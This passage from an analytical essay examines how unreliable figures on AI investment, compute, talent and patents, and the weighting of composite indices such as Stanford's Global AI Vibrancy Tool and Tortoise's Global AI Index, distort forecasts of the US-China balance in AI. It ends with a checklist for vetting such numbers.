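| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, $43.4 billion | 54% | $370 billion |
| Internet Society of China, $10.3 billion | −5% | $8 billion |

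The largest 2020 figure is about 7 times the smallest, while the largest projection is 166 times the smallest. None of the three projections is a sensible forecast. The lower two rows also contain a series break, because they join Jamieson's spending figure to someone else's figure for an industry or market.

The 80 per cent growth rate may also be affected by a break in the series. If Jamieson's numbers came from two different world forecasts, the rate partly reflects the difference between the forecasters. IDC, whose world figure for 2017 was also $12.0 billion, expected growth of only 48 per cent a year to 2021.

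### Ratios and logarithms

Some data errors affect a forecast less than they affect the headline figure. American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's on Quid's figures, or 14 times if China's total includes a rough allowance for state guidance funds. The allowance lowers the headline ratio by 38 per cent.

Models of AI progress often use the logarithm of an input, on the assumption that each doubling brings a similar gain. The natural logarithms of the two ratios (23.1 and 14.2 before rounding) are 3.14 and 2.66, a fall of only 15 per cent. If a model assumes that a tenfold lead in investment gives a six-month lead in capability, the United States would lead by 8.2 months with the higher ratio and 6.9 months with the lower one. Even with the OECD's ratio of 7, which is based on deals classified by the investor's country, the lead would be about 5 months.

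Taking logarithms doesn't remove an error in the growth rate. A definition that widens by 10 per cent every year adds the same amount to the logarithm each time, so the error keeps growing.

### The US commission's warning about China

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made one of the best-known forecasts of national AI capability. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* said that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade if current trends did not change.

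The warning doesn't name the trends, define leadership or give a probability, so nobody can work out how much a better budget figure would have changed it. The growing share of NeurIPS authors who work in China fits the warning, but the sharp rise in the American lead in private investment in 2025 doesn't. Correcting the faults in both series would not resolve this conflict, because one counts people and the other counts money.

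Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) turned the commission's conditional possibility into a prediction and made money the deciding factor. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, the commission's leaders had called China "an AI peer in many areas" and said they took seriously its ambition to lead.

### China's share of compute in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario of rapid AI progress that a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Most of its assumptions have numbers, so it is much easier to check than the commission's warning.

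One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, and that China will hold a roughly constant 12 per cent. The projection for the world total has held up well so far. It was 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts cumulative sales by then at roughly 20 million.

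China's share is harder to pin down, partly because Dean estimated what Chinese organisations use, not what they own. For the end of 2024, he assumed that they used everything owned by China's four largest technology companies (9 per cent of the world total) and about half of the 9 per cent owned by the "rest of the world", much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, which gives about 14 per cent. Dean expects those two ownership shares to fall to 8 and 5 per cent in 2027. The same rule then gives 10.5 per cent, but he puts China's share at around 13 per cent.

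Other estimates differ in what they count. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China had about 15 per cent of advanced chips in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000.

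Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese hardware does less computation per watt. The forecast is part of a scenario that builds on AI 2027's numbers.

| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced chips suitable for AI, 2024 | 15% |
| Dean | Compute that Chinese organisations use, end of 2024 | 14% |
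| Europe 2031 | Compute in China's hands, by power | 11.5% |
| Epoch AI, with the median for smuggled chips | Chips owned, end of 2025 | 8–10% |
| Epoch AI | Chips owned, without smuggled ones, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |

The fourth row adds 660,000 to 5 per cent of 20 million, which gives 8 per cent. The share rises to 10 per cent if smuggled chips are a third of China's total, as Epoch AI estimates. Rented capacity abroad may have added another million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would bring China's use close to Dean's figure of 12 per cent. Europe 2031's 11.5 per cent does not confirm that figure, because the units differ. Europe 2031 also projects that China will have 15 per cent of the world's AI power capacity in 2031, which would be about 6.5 per cent of the world's AI computing performance if the efficiency gap stays the same.

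These differences change the size of the American lead in the scenario, but not which country leads. The AI Futures Project assumes that China pools two thirds of its compute, which is 10 per cent of the world total, in one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, so by the formula for dates the Chinese project would be four to seven months behind, close to the scenario's three to six months. If China had 8 per cent of the world's compute and pooled the same fraction, the lag would be 10 to 13 months.

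The assumption about whether Chinese companies will pool their chips matters more than the data. The AI Futures Project puts DeepSeek's share of world compute at barely 1 per cent, a tenth of the pooled project's share. Better chip statistics can't show whether the Chinese government will make its companies pool their chips.

The group gives head counts of researchers little weight. In its model, a 1,000-fold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, so it concludes that China having two to four times America's talent would barely matter. But if speed follows a power law, four times the talent would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. In that case, flaws in talent statistics would affect the forecast more than the group assumes.

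### Questions that settle on published figures

A forecasting question is resolved using a published figure, so any error in that figure carries into the result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) asked experts to forecast global private investment in AI. The question gave $130 billion as the figure for 2024, and the median forecast for 2030 was $260 billion. The question was to be resolved using Our World in Data's series.

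Investment passed that forecast in 2025, the same year the experts made it. Stanford HAI's 2025 total of $344.66 billion is about $290 billion in the 2021 dollars that Our World in Data uses. Better data would not have prevented this miss, because a few very large deals drove much of the rise.

The question's wording could also distort forecasts, because it specifies "billion USD" without a price year, while Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) reports constant 2021 dollars. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year after 2025, the 2030 figure will be about a third higher in current dollars than in the series. The settlement rule also links to a different chart, which shows all corporate investment by type. Its 2025 total is 69 per cent higher than private investment alone, so an expert who followed the link may have forecast the wrong quantity.

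Two of the panel's other questions have weak baselines.

- The experts learned that AI assisted 2 per cent of American work hours in 2024, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18 per cent. A revised version of the source paper implies 4.1 per cent. Experts who had reasoned that use would grow ninefold would have answered 37 per cent from the newer baseline.
- A question on the share of scientific papers that engage with AI will settle on a repeat of a 2024 study. That study's keyword list isn't public, so another team may have to write its own, and a longer list would raise the share.

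In 2023, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked, *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed $300 billion?* To guard against revisions, it planned to settle the question using the figure "as first published" in the 2024 AI Index. The crowd gave a 24 per cent chance of yes, and the answer was no.

That rule fixes the answer but not the starting point. The question's baseline was $176.47 billion for 2021, from the 2022 edition of the AI Index, so reaching $300 billion would have taken growth of 70 per cent in two years. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the latest edition, gives $360 billion for 2021. By that count, investment was already well above the threshold before the question opened. Question writers could avoid this by restating the baseline when a new edition changes it, though earlier forecasts would still reflect the old one.

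How wrong a forecast looks can also depend on definitions. In *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI*, will_aldred and elifland (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the ratio for each of several years. The scale on the chart of forecasts once stopped at 10, so the crowd presumably expected a ratio far below the 23 in Quid's data for 2025. The miss would be much smaller against the OECD's ratio by company, which is 14. A separate Metaculus crowd forecast that investment in AI companies in 2025 would be $634 billion in 2021 dollars. That is 29 per cent too high when compared with Stanford HAI's corporate total, and more than double the total for private investment.

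The definition or description of a series can change while a forecasting question is open. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) presented CSET's estimates from 2015 onwards and described them as private-market investment such as venture capital. By May 2026 the same chart had become Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which starts in 2016 and explicitly includes mergers and acquisitions. It is unclear whether CSET had begun to count acquisitions or Our World in Data had only improved the description, and anyone judging a question written in 2025 would have to find out.

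If a data series disappears, questions that depend on it are usually voided, as happened when CSET's Foretell project lost access to its contract data. For investment, the panel run by Murphy and colleagues would instead have its staff make their own estimate with help from at least three experts. The question could then still be resolved, but on a different measure from the one the panel forecast.

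### Whether inputs predict capability

Even with perfect data on money and chips, forecasters would still have to estimate how much capability they produce. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute drives AI progress and that other factors matter mainly because they make more compute possible. Forecasters should therefore start by extending recent trends in compute and in the investment and electricity it needs.

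Better algorithms complicate this, because they let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this measure, though its documentation describes it as a simplification.

Estimates of yearly growth in effective compute depend heavily on the figure used for algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for algorithms, then rounds the result down to 10. It also cites a sixfold estimate for algorithms from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, which would double the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts yearly growth at fivefold for training compute and two- to sixfold for algorithms.

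| Source | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute, per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From AGI to ASI* | 3.75 | 3 | 11 (rounded to 10) | 1,000 |
| The same, with Ho and colleagues' estimate | 3.75 | 6 | 22.5 | 11,000 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high | 5 | 6 | 30 | 27,000 |

The last column shows growth as a multiple of the starting level. After three years, uncertainty about algorithms alone amounts to a factor of 27, while the estimates of China's share of compute differ by a factor of about three.

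Algorithmic progress matters less when comparing countries if ideas spread quickly, because both sides get the same improvement and the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. The AI Futures Project argues that ideas do spread, through published papers, staff who change jobs, and theft. If they don't, and algorithms improve sixfold a year, a country seven months behind in algorithms would need 2.8 times as much compute as the leader to match it.

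A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. A country's total compute is also a loose guide to its AI capabilities, because much of it is used for other work. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's 16 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

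Forecasters have also found inputs easier to predict than results. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute had grown mostly as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, but that progress across all the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. The group says that most of its uncertainty about the timing of AI progress comes from how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

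These forecasts missed in both directions. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents overestimated the best score on the same test at the end of 2025, expecting 88 per cent when it was 81, and underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by about half. One year is a short period to judge by, and compute may predict the whole field's direction over a decade much better than it predicts one benchmark a few months ahead.

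### Whether rough numbers are better than none

The usual defence of weak statistics is that officials have to make decisions about chip exports and research budgets anyway. If they ignore the numbers, they will still have to guess about other countries, and their guess may be less accurate.

This defence is right if people give each number the weight it deserves. When a forecaster already has an estimate and sees a new figure, the best weight for the new figure is

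var(prior) ÷ (var(prior) + var(error))

where var(prior) is the uncertainty in the earlier estimate. Suppose that estimate is typically off by 1.5 doublings, a variance of 2.25. A chip count that is typically off by half a doubling deserves a weight of 0.9. A guidance fund's target, if it is typically off by three doublings as a guide to spending, deserves 0.2. The target still adds a little information, so ignoring it completely would be a mistake, but a smaller one than taking it at face value.

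The formula assumes that the new figure is as likely to be too high as too low, and that the forecaster knows roughly how large its errors are. The $70 billion claim met neither condition. It was probably far too high, and circular reporting made it look well confirmed, so a reader could easily have given it a weight near 1. Acharya and Arnold stated how uncertain their estimate of Chinese public research spending was, so readers could weight it properly.

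Dean also labels how certain the parts of the compute forecast are. The sections on chip production and chip ownership are "uncertain but informed", while the section on how companies divide their compute between training, research and customers is "a best guess". A forecaster who uses these sections can give the last one less weight.

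## Which indicators are good enough to compare countries

An indicator can be good enough for one comparison but not for another. Published totals for private AI investment are accurate enough to show that American companies raise far more than Chinese ones. They can't show whether British companies raise as much as Chinese ones, because the OECD's 2025 totals for the two countries are almost equal, while Quid's total for China is about twice its total for Britain.

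Comparisons differ in how much accuracy they need. An analyst who only wants to know whether one country has about as much as another or ten times as much can tolerate an error of a factor of two or three. Ranking countries requires errors smaller than the gaps between countries next to each other in the ranking. An indicator can show a trend within one country even if its level is quite wrong, as long as the method stays the same.

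### Seven tests

Colvin and colleagues used four conditions to decide which Chinese budget lines they could compare with American ones. Judging all kinds of indicators requires a wider set of conditions.

- Written definition: the publisher explains what counts in enough detail for someone else to repeat the count.
- Same definition in each country: a project or company that counts in one country would also count in another.
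- Stable method: the publisher keeps the method the same, or recalculates earlier years after changing it.
- Similar coverage: the source misses about the same share of activity in each country.
- Agreement: sources that collected their data separately give similar answers.
- Closeness to capability: the figure says something about what a country's organisations can build and run.
- Resistance to gaming: people with a stake in the number can't easily raise it without improving what it stands for.

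The table gives a judgement on each indicator, and the last column gives the strongest comparison it can support.

| Indicator | Written definition | Same in each country | Stable method | Similar coverage | Sources agree | Close to capability | Hard to game | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government budgets | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Weak: order of magnitude, or trend within one country |
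| Private investment | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Fair: order of magnitude |
| Pledges | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Unusable: none |
| Talent counts | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Fair: order of magnitude, for one named group |
| Compute | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Good: ranking, where gaps are large |
| Papers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Weak: order of magnitude |
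| Patents | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Weak: trend within one country |
| Model counts | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Weak: order of magnitude |
| Model tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Good: ranking of released models |

An indicator that fails an important test isn't good enough to compare countries, even if it passes most of the others. Patent offices keep excellent records, but a Chinese city that pays people to obtain patents can raise the national count without any improvement in research.

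Only compute and model tests come close to giving country rankings that hold under reasonable changes of definition, source and year. Estimates of China's share of world compute range from about 5 to 15 per cent, but all put it far behind the United States. Broad tests of released models also rank the United States ahead of China, though a Chinese model has won a public vote on web-page coding.

Talent counts look more precise than they are. In The Economist's sample of 600 conference papers from 2025, China had 37 per cent of authors and the United States had 32 per cent. By MacroPolo's rule, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points on each share. The ranges overlap, so China's lead is likely but not certain.

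### How a composite ranking works

To build a composite indicator, compilers first have to put dollars, papers and chips on a common scale, which statisticians call normalising. A common method, min-max normalising, gives the highest country 100 and the lowest 0:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

They then multiply each score by a weight that reflects its importance and add up the results. The choice of weights can change which country ranks first. In the example below, three invented countries differ in AI investment and in the number of AI papers they publish.

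| | Arden | Belmar | Corva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $50 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Papers | 10,000 | 34,000 | 40,000 |
| Investment score | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Papers score | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Total, 60% investment and 40% papers | 60 | 47 | 40 |
| Total, 50% each | 50 | 52.5 | 50 |
| Total, 40% investment and 60% papers | 40 | 58 | 60 |

The three sets of weights are all defensible, but each country comes first under one of them, and the last set reverses the whole ranking produced by the first.

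A country's min-max score also depends on the leader's value. If one huge deal raises Arden's investment to $90 billion, Arden's total doesn't change, because it already has the maximum investment score. But Belmar's investment score falls from 25 to 12.5, and with equal weights its total falls to 46.25. Belmar drops from first place to last, although nothing there has changed.

A country's min-max score can fall even when its investment grows. China's private AI investment rose 60 per cent, from $7.76 billion in 2023 to $12.4 billion in 2025, while American investment rose from $67.22 billion to $285.9 billion. If the lowest country is close to zero, China's min-max score for investment fell from about 12 to about 4 out of 100.

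### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses this method to rank 36 countries. The 2024 edition has 42 indicators in eight "pillars" (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*). Four senior members of the AI Index team each set weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. Research has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, policy 4, and the other four pillars 1 or 2 each. The team lowered the weights of indicators with thin coverage and set three of them to zero.

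For 2023 the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21 and India 25.54. Only 9 points separated third place from tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in weights can substantially change the ranks of countries in the middle.

The published weights show how much each indicator can contribute to the total.

- Having a national AI strategy is worth up to 4.4 points out of 100, and the tool records only whether a strategy exists. The gap between the United Arab Emirates in fifth place and Japan in ninth was 4.25 points. Most of the leading countries already have a strategy, so this matters more further down the table.
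- The TOP500 list of supercomputers supplies 8.8 per cent of the total, despite its poor coverage of AI and of China.
- LinkedIn supplies 10.5 per cent. Where a country has no data, the tool uses the median of the other countries, so mainland China, which is missing from LinkedIn's sample, presumably gets an average score on these indicators.

Stanford HAI revised its Global AI Vibrancy Tool in November 2025. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a streamlined set of indicators and data up to 2024. The number of scored indicators fell from 42 to 23, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*.

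The revision changed past rankings as well. The 2024 edition ranked Britain third and India fourth for 2023. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports that the new edition ranks Britain sixth and India seventh for 2023, and Britain fifth and India third for 2024. Within the new edition, India therefore climbed four places in a year and Britain climbed one. Comparing the old edition's 2023 ranks with the new edition's 2024 ranks would instead show India climbing one place and Britain falling two. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) presented the four-place climb as India overtaking Britain, South Korea, Singapore and Japan, but the old edition already ranked India above all of them except Britain.

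Recalculating 2023 under the new method was right because it gives a consistent series. It also shows that where a country ranks between third and seventh depends largely on the choice of indicators.

### The Tortoise index and its sensitivity

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) presents a sensitivity analysis of the 2023 Global AI Index, testing how far its results move when the assumptions behind them change. The index, produced by the British news company Tortoise Media, scored 62 countries in seven areas and gave the most weight to research (0.26) and commercial ventures (0.24).

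Campello and colleagues recalculated Tortoise's ranking many times with random weights. The United States and China stayed first and second, Britain dropped from fourth to seventh, and Germany rose from eighth to fifth. They also kept Tortoise's order of importance and varied only the sizes of the weights. Britain then stayed fourth, but Canada moved from fifth to between sixth and ninth, depending on the method.

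Random weights are a harsh test, because some draws put government strategy above research. The United States and China kept their places anyway, so their ranks are very secure. Britain's fourth place is reasonable for readers who agree that research and commercial ventures matter most. Canada's fifth place is too fragile to use, because moving just 0.01 of weight from the operating environment (Tortoise's term for areas such as regulation) to infrastructure swapped Canada with South Korea.

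The team also found that the areas overlap. Countries' research scores correlated at about 0.85 with both their development and commercial scores. These three areas carry 64 per cent of the weight, so the index partly counts the same strength three times. The overlap matters less than the weights do, since one of the team's corrections for it swapped only two pairs of adjacent countries in the top ten.

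How an index combines its scores can also change the order of countries. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, while a geometric average (for two scores, the square root of their product) penalises imbalance. A country with scores of 90 and 10 ranks above one with 45 and 45 on the ordinary average, by 50 to 45, but below it on the geometric one, by 30 to 45. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) checked for such effects and found that weights, structure and averaging method mattered for a few countries, mostly in the middle of the ranking. The indicator with the largest effect on ranks was the share of low-carbon energy, which has little to do with AI capability.

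The 2024 edition of Tortoise's Global AI Index has new indicators and covers 83 countries, according to Security Informed. It also separates scale, a country's total capacity, from intensity, its capacity relative to population and economy. This is an improvement because the choice between them can change rankings considerably. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool can also rank countries per head, which put Luxembourg first and the United States third for 2023.

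### Indices of readiness

Some indices rank countries differently because they measure something other than capability. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reports the index's 2023 scores as 0.771 for the United States, 0.698 for France and 0.635 for China. Stanford's tool put China second and France sixth for the same year. France may well be better prepared than China to adopt AI, but the index doesn't show that France can build better models.

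Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments by their readiness to use AI in public services. Its index covered 193 countries with 39 indicators when Stanford HAI compared the main indices in 2024, and the 2025 edition has 69. A country's rank can therefore change because of the new indicators. The index is suitable for checking whether a government has policies, data and skills, but not for forecasting which country will lead in AI.

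Indices that reward policy documents also encourage governments to publish them just to raise their scores. Levy Yeyati (2025) argues that the leading readiness indices favour formal strategies and patents and overlook countries that put AI to use first, which he thinks particularly disadvantages Latin America. He proposes a standard baseline index with a second one for local conditions. The second would probably be fairer to those countries, but harder to compare across regions.

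### For and against composites

Policymakers want a single index they can trust, and the OECD gave this as a reason for building its own. A composite index also covers more of the subject than any single indicator, and if the errors in its parts are random and unrelated, many cancel out. To publish one, the compiler must find comparable data for dozens of countries, which other researchers can then use. Stanford's tool lets users change the weights and check a ranking for themselves.

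Averaging indicators into a composite score doesn't cancel the biases they share. If several indicators miss Chinese activity, the composite will look precise but be too low for China. A single score also hides why a country ranks where it does, which a forecaster needs to know to predict what will happen next. A composite also isn't independent evidence, so an analyst who cites both Quid's investment totals and the Vibrancy Tool is using Quid's data twice.

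The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, by the OECD and the European Commission, deals with some of this in ten steps, including weighting, aggregation and sensitivity analysis. Following them makes an index easier to check. The Commission also advises its officials to justify weights on ethical, scientific or legal grounds.

The OECD says that its OECD.AI Index, last updated in February 2026, "is not intended as a country ranking" and that changes between years need careful interpretation. The index covers only OECD members, so it leaves out China and India. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) first ranked the European Union alongside member states such as Germany and France, so the same activity appeared in the list twice. Fierce Network later removed the EU.

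Composite indices are useful for getting an overview or prompting questions, but separate indicators are almost always better for forecasting. The composites all rank the United States and China as the top two in AI activity, which most forecasters already knew.

### Official series and attempts to improve them

Official statistics have some of the same faults, but they have an important advantage because public bodies, unlike commercial suppliers, must document their methods, update their figures on a schedule and keep old editions. Analysts could find the series break in NITRD's research totals, for example, because both editions were public.

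Categories in official statistics have awkward boundaries because officials draw them to manage programmes. The industry may also look quite different by the time officials have collected the data. Official series are therefore best for trends within one country.

The most ambitious attempt at a better indicator is the joint OECD and European Commission estimate of AI investment. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes the method, which multiplies each kind of spending by an estimate of AI's share of it. For computer hardware and software, that estimate is AI's share of information technology patents. For research, it combines AI's shares of patents and publications, and for university teaching, it is the share of degree programmes that are in AI. If companies spent €10 billion on hardware and 8 per cent of information technology patents were for AI, the method would record €0.8 billion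 of AI investment.

This method applies one written definition to every country, which no investment tracker does for both public and private money. But it relies on patents, so extending it to China would bring in the effects of Chinese patent subsidies. Outside the EU, the comparison so far covers only research, data and equipment in the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. The estimates over time also leave out specialists' and university teachers' pay, so they are not comparable with the full €257 billion estimate for 2023.

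That estimate has already caused confusion about a policy target. In 2018 the EU set a goal of €20 billion a year of AI investment by 2030. According to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, Europe had "largely met" the goal in 2023. But the €257 billion estimate is nearly 13 times the goal and uses a much broader method than the Commission's earlier estimate. The EU should restate the goal in the new terms or keep measuring it in the old ones.

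The OECD notes that the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP statistics, treats data as an asset for the first time. The system still has no standard definition of AI investment. Adding a separate line for AI to every country's national accounts would be the biggest improvement available, but it is likely to take years.

Progress on compute is more modest. OECD researchers have tried counting the cloud regions in each country that offer AI chips to the public. Anyone can repeat this count from providers' websites, but it leaves out private data centres and doesn't show how many chips each region has. Companies could fill these gaps by reporting the number of chips by location and owner, though many would treat that as a trade secret.

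Smaller fixes can also help. The *Global Innovation Index 2025*, from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, now counts international patents by the inventor's origin instead of the first-named applicant's. Counting AI patents the same way could reduce the distortion from subsidiaries in places such as Luxembourg. Stanford HAI plans to add three- or five-year averages to the Vibrancy Tool, so that one unusual deal affects a country's rank less.

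### Before using a number

A forecaster can check most figures in under an hour.

1. Find out who first measured the number. Treat every source that repeats it as one source.
2. Write down what it counts, the period, the currency and price year, the stage of spending, and the rule for assigning countries. If any of these is missing, use the number for an order of magnitude at most.
3. Do the same for the other country's figure. Convert whatever differs, or drop the comparison.
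4. Look up the same year in two editions. If the figures differ by more than the change you want to measure, don't use them for a trend.
5. Find a second source that collected its own data, and take the gap between the two as a minimum for the error.
6. Recalculate with another reasonable definition. If the order of the countries changes, don't rank them.
7. Enter a range in the forecast, and save a dated copy of the data in case the publisher revises it.
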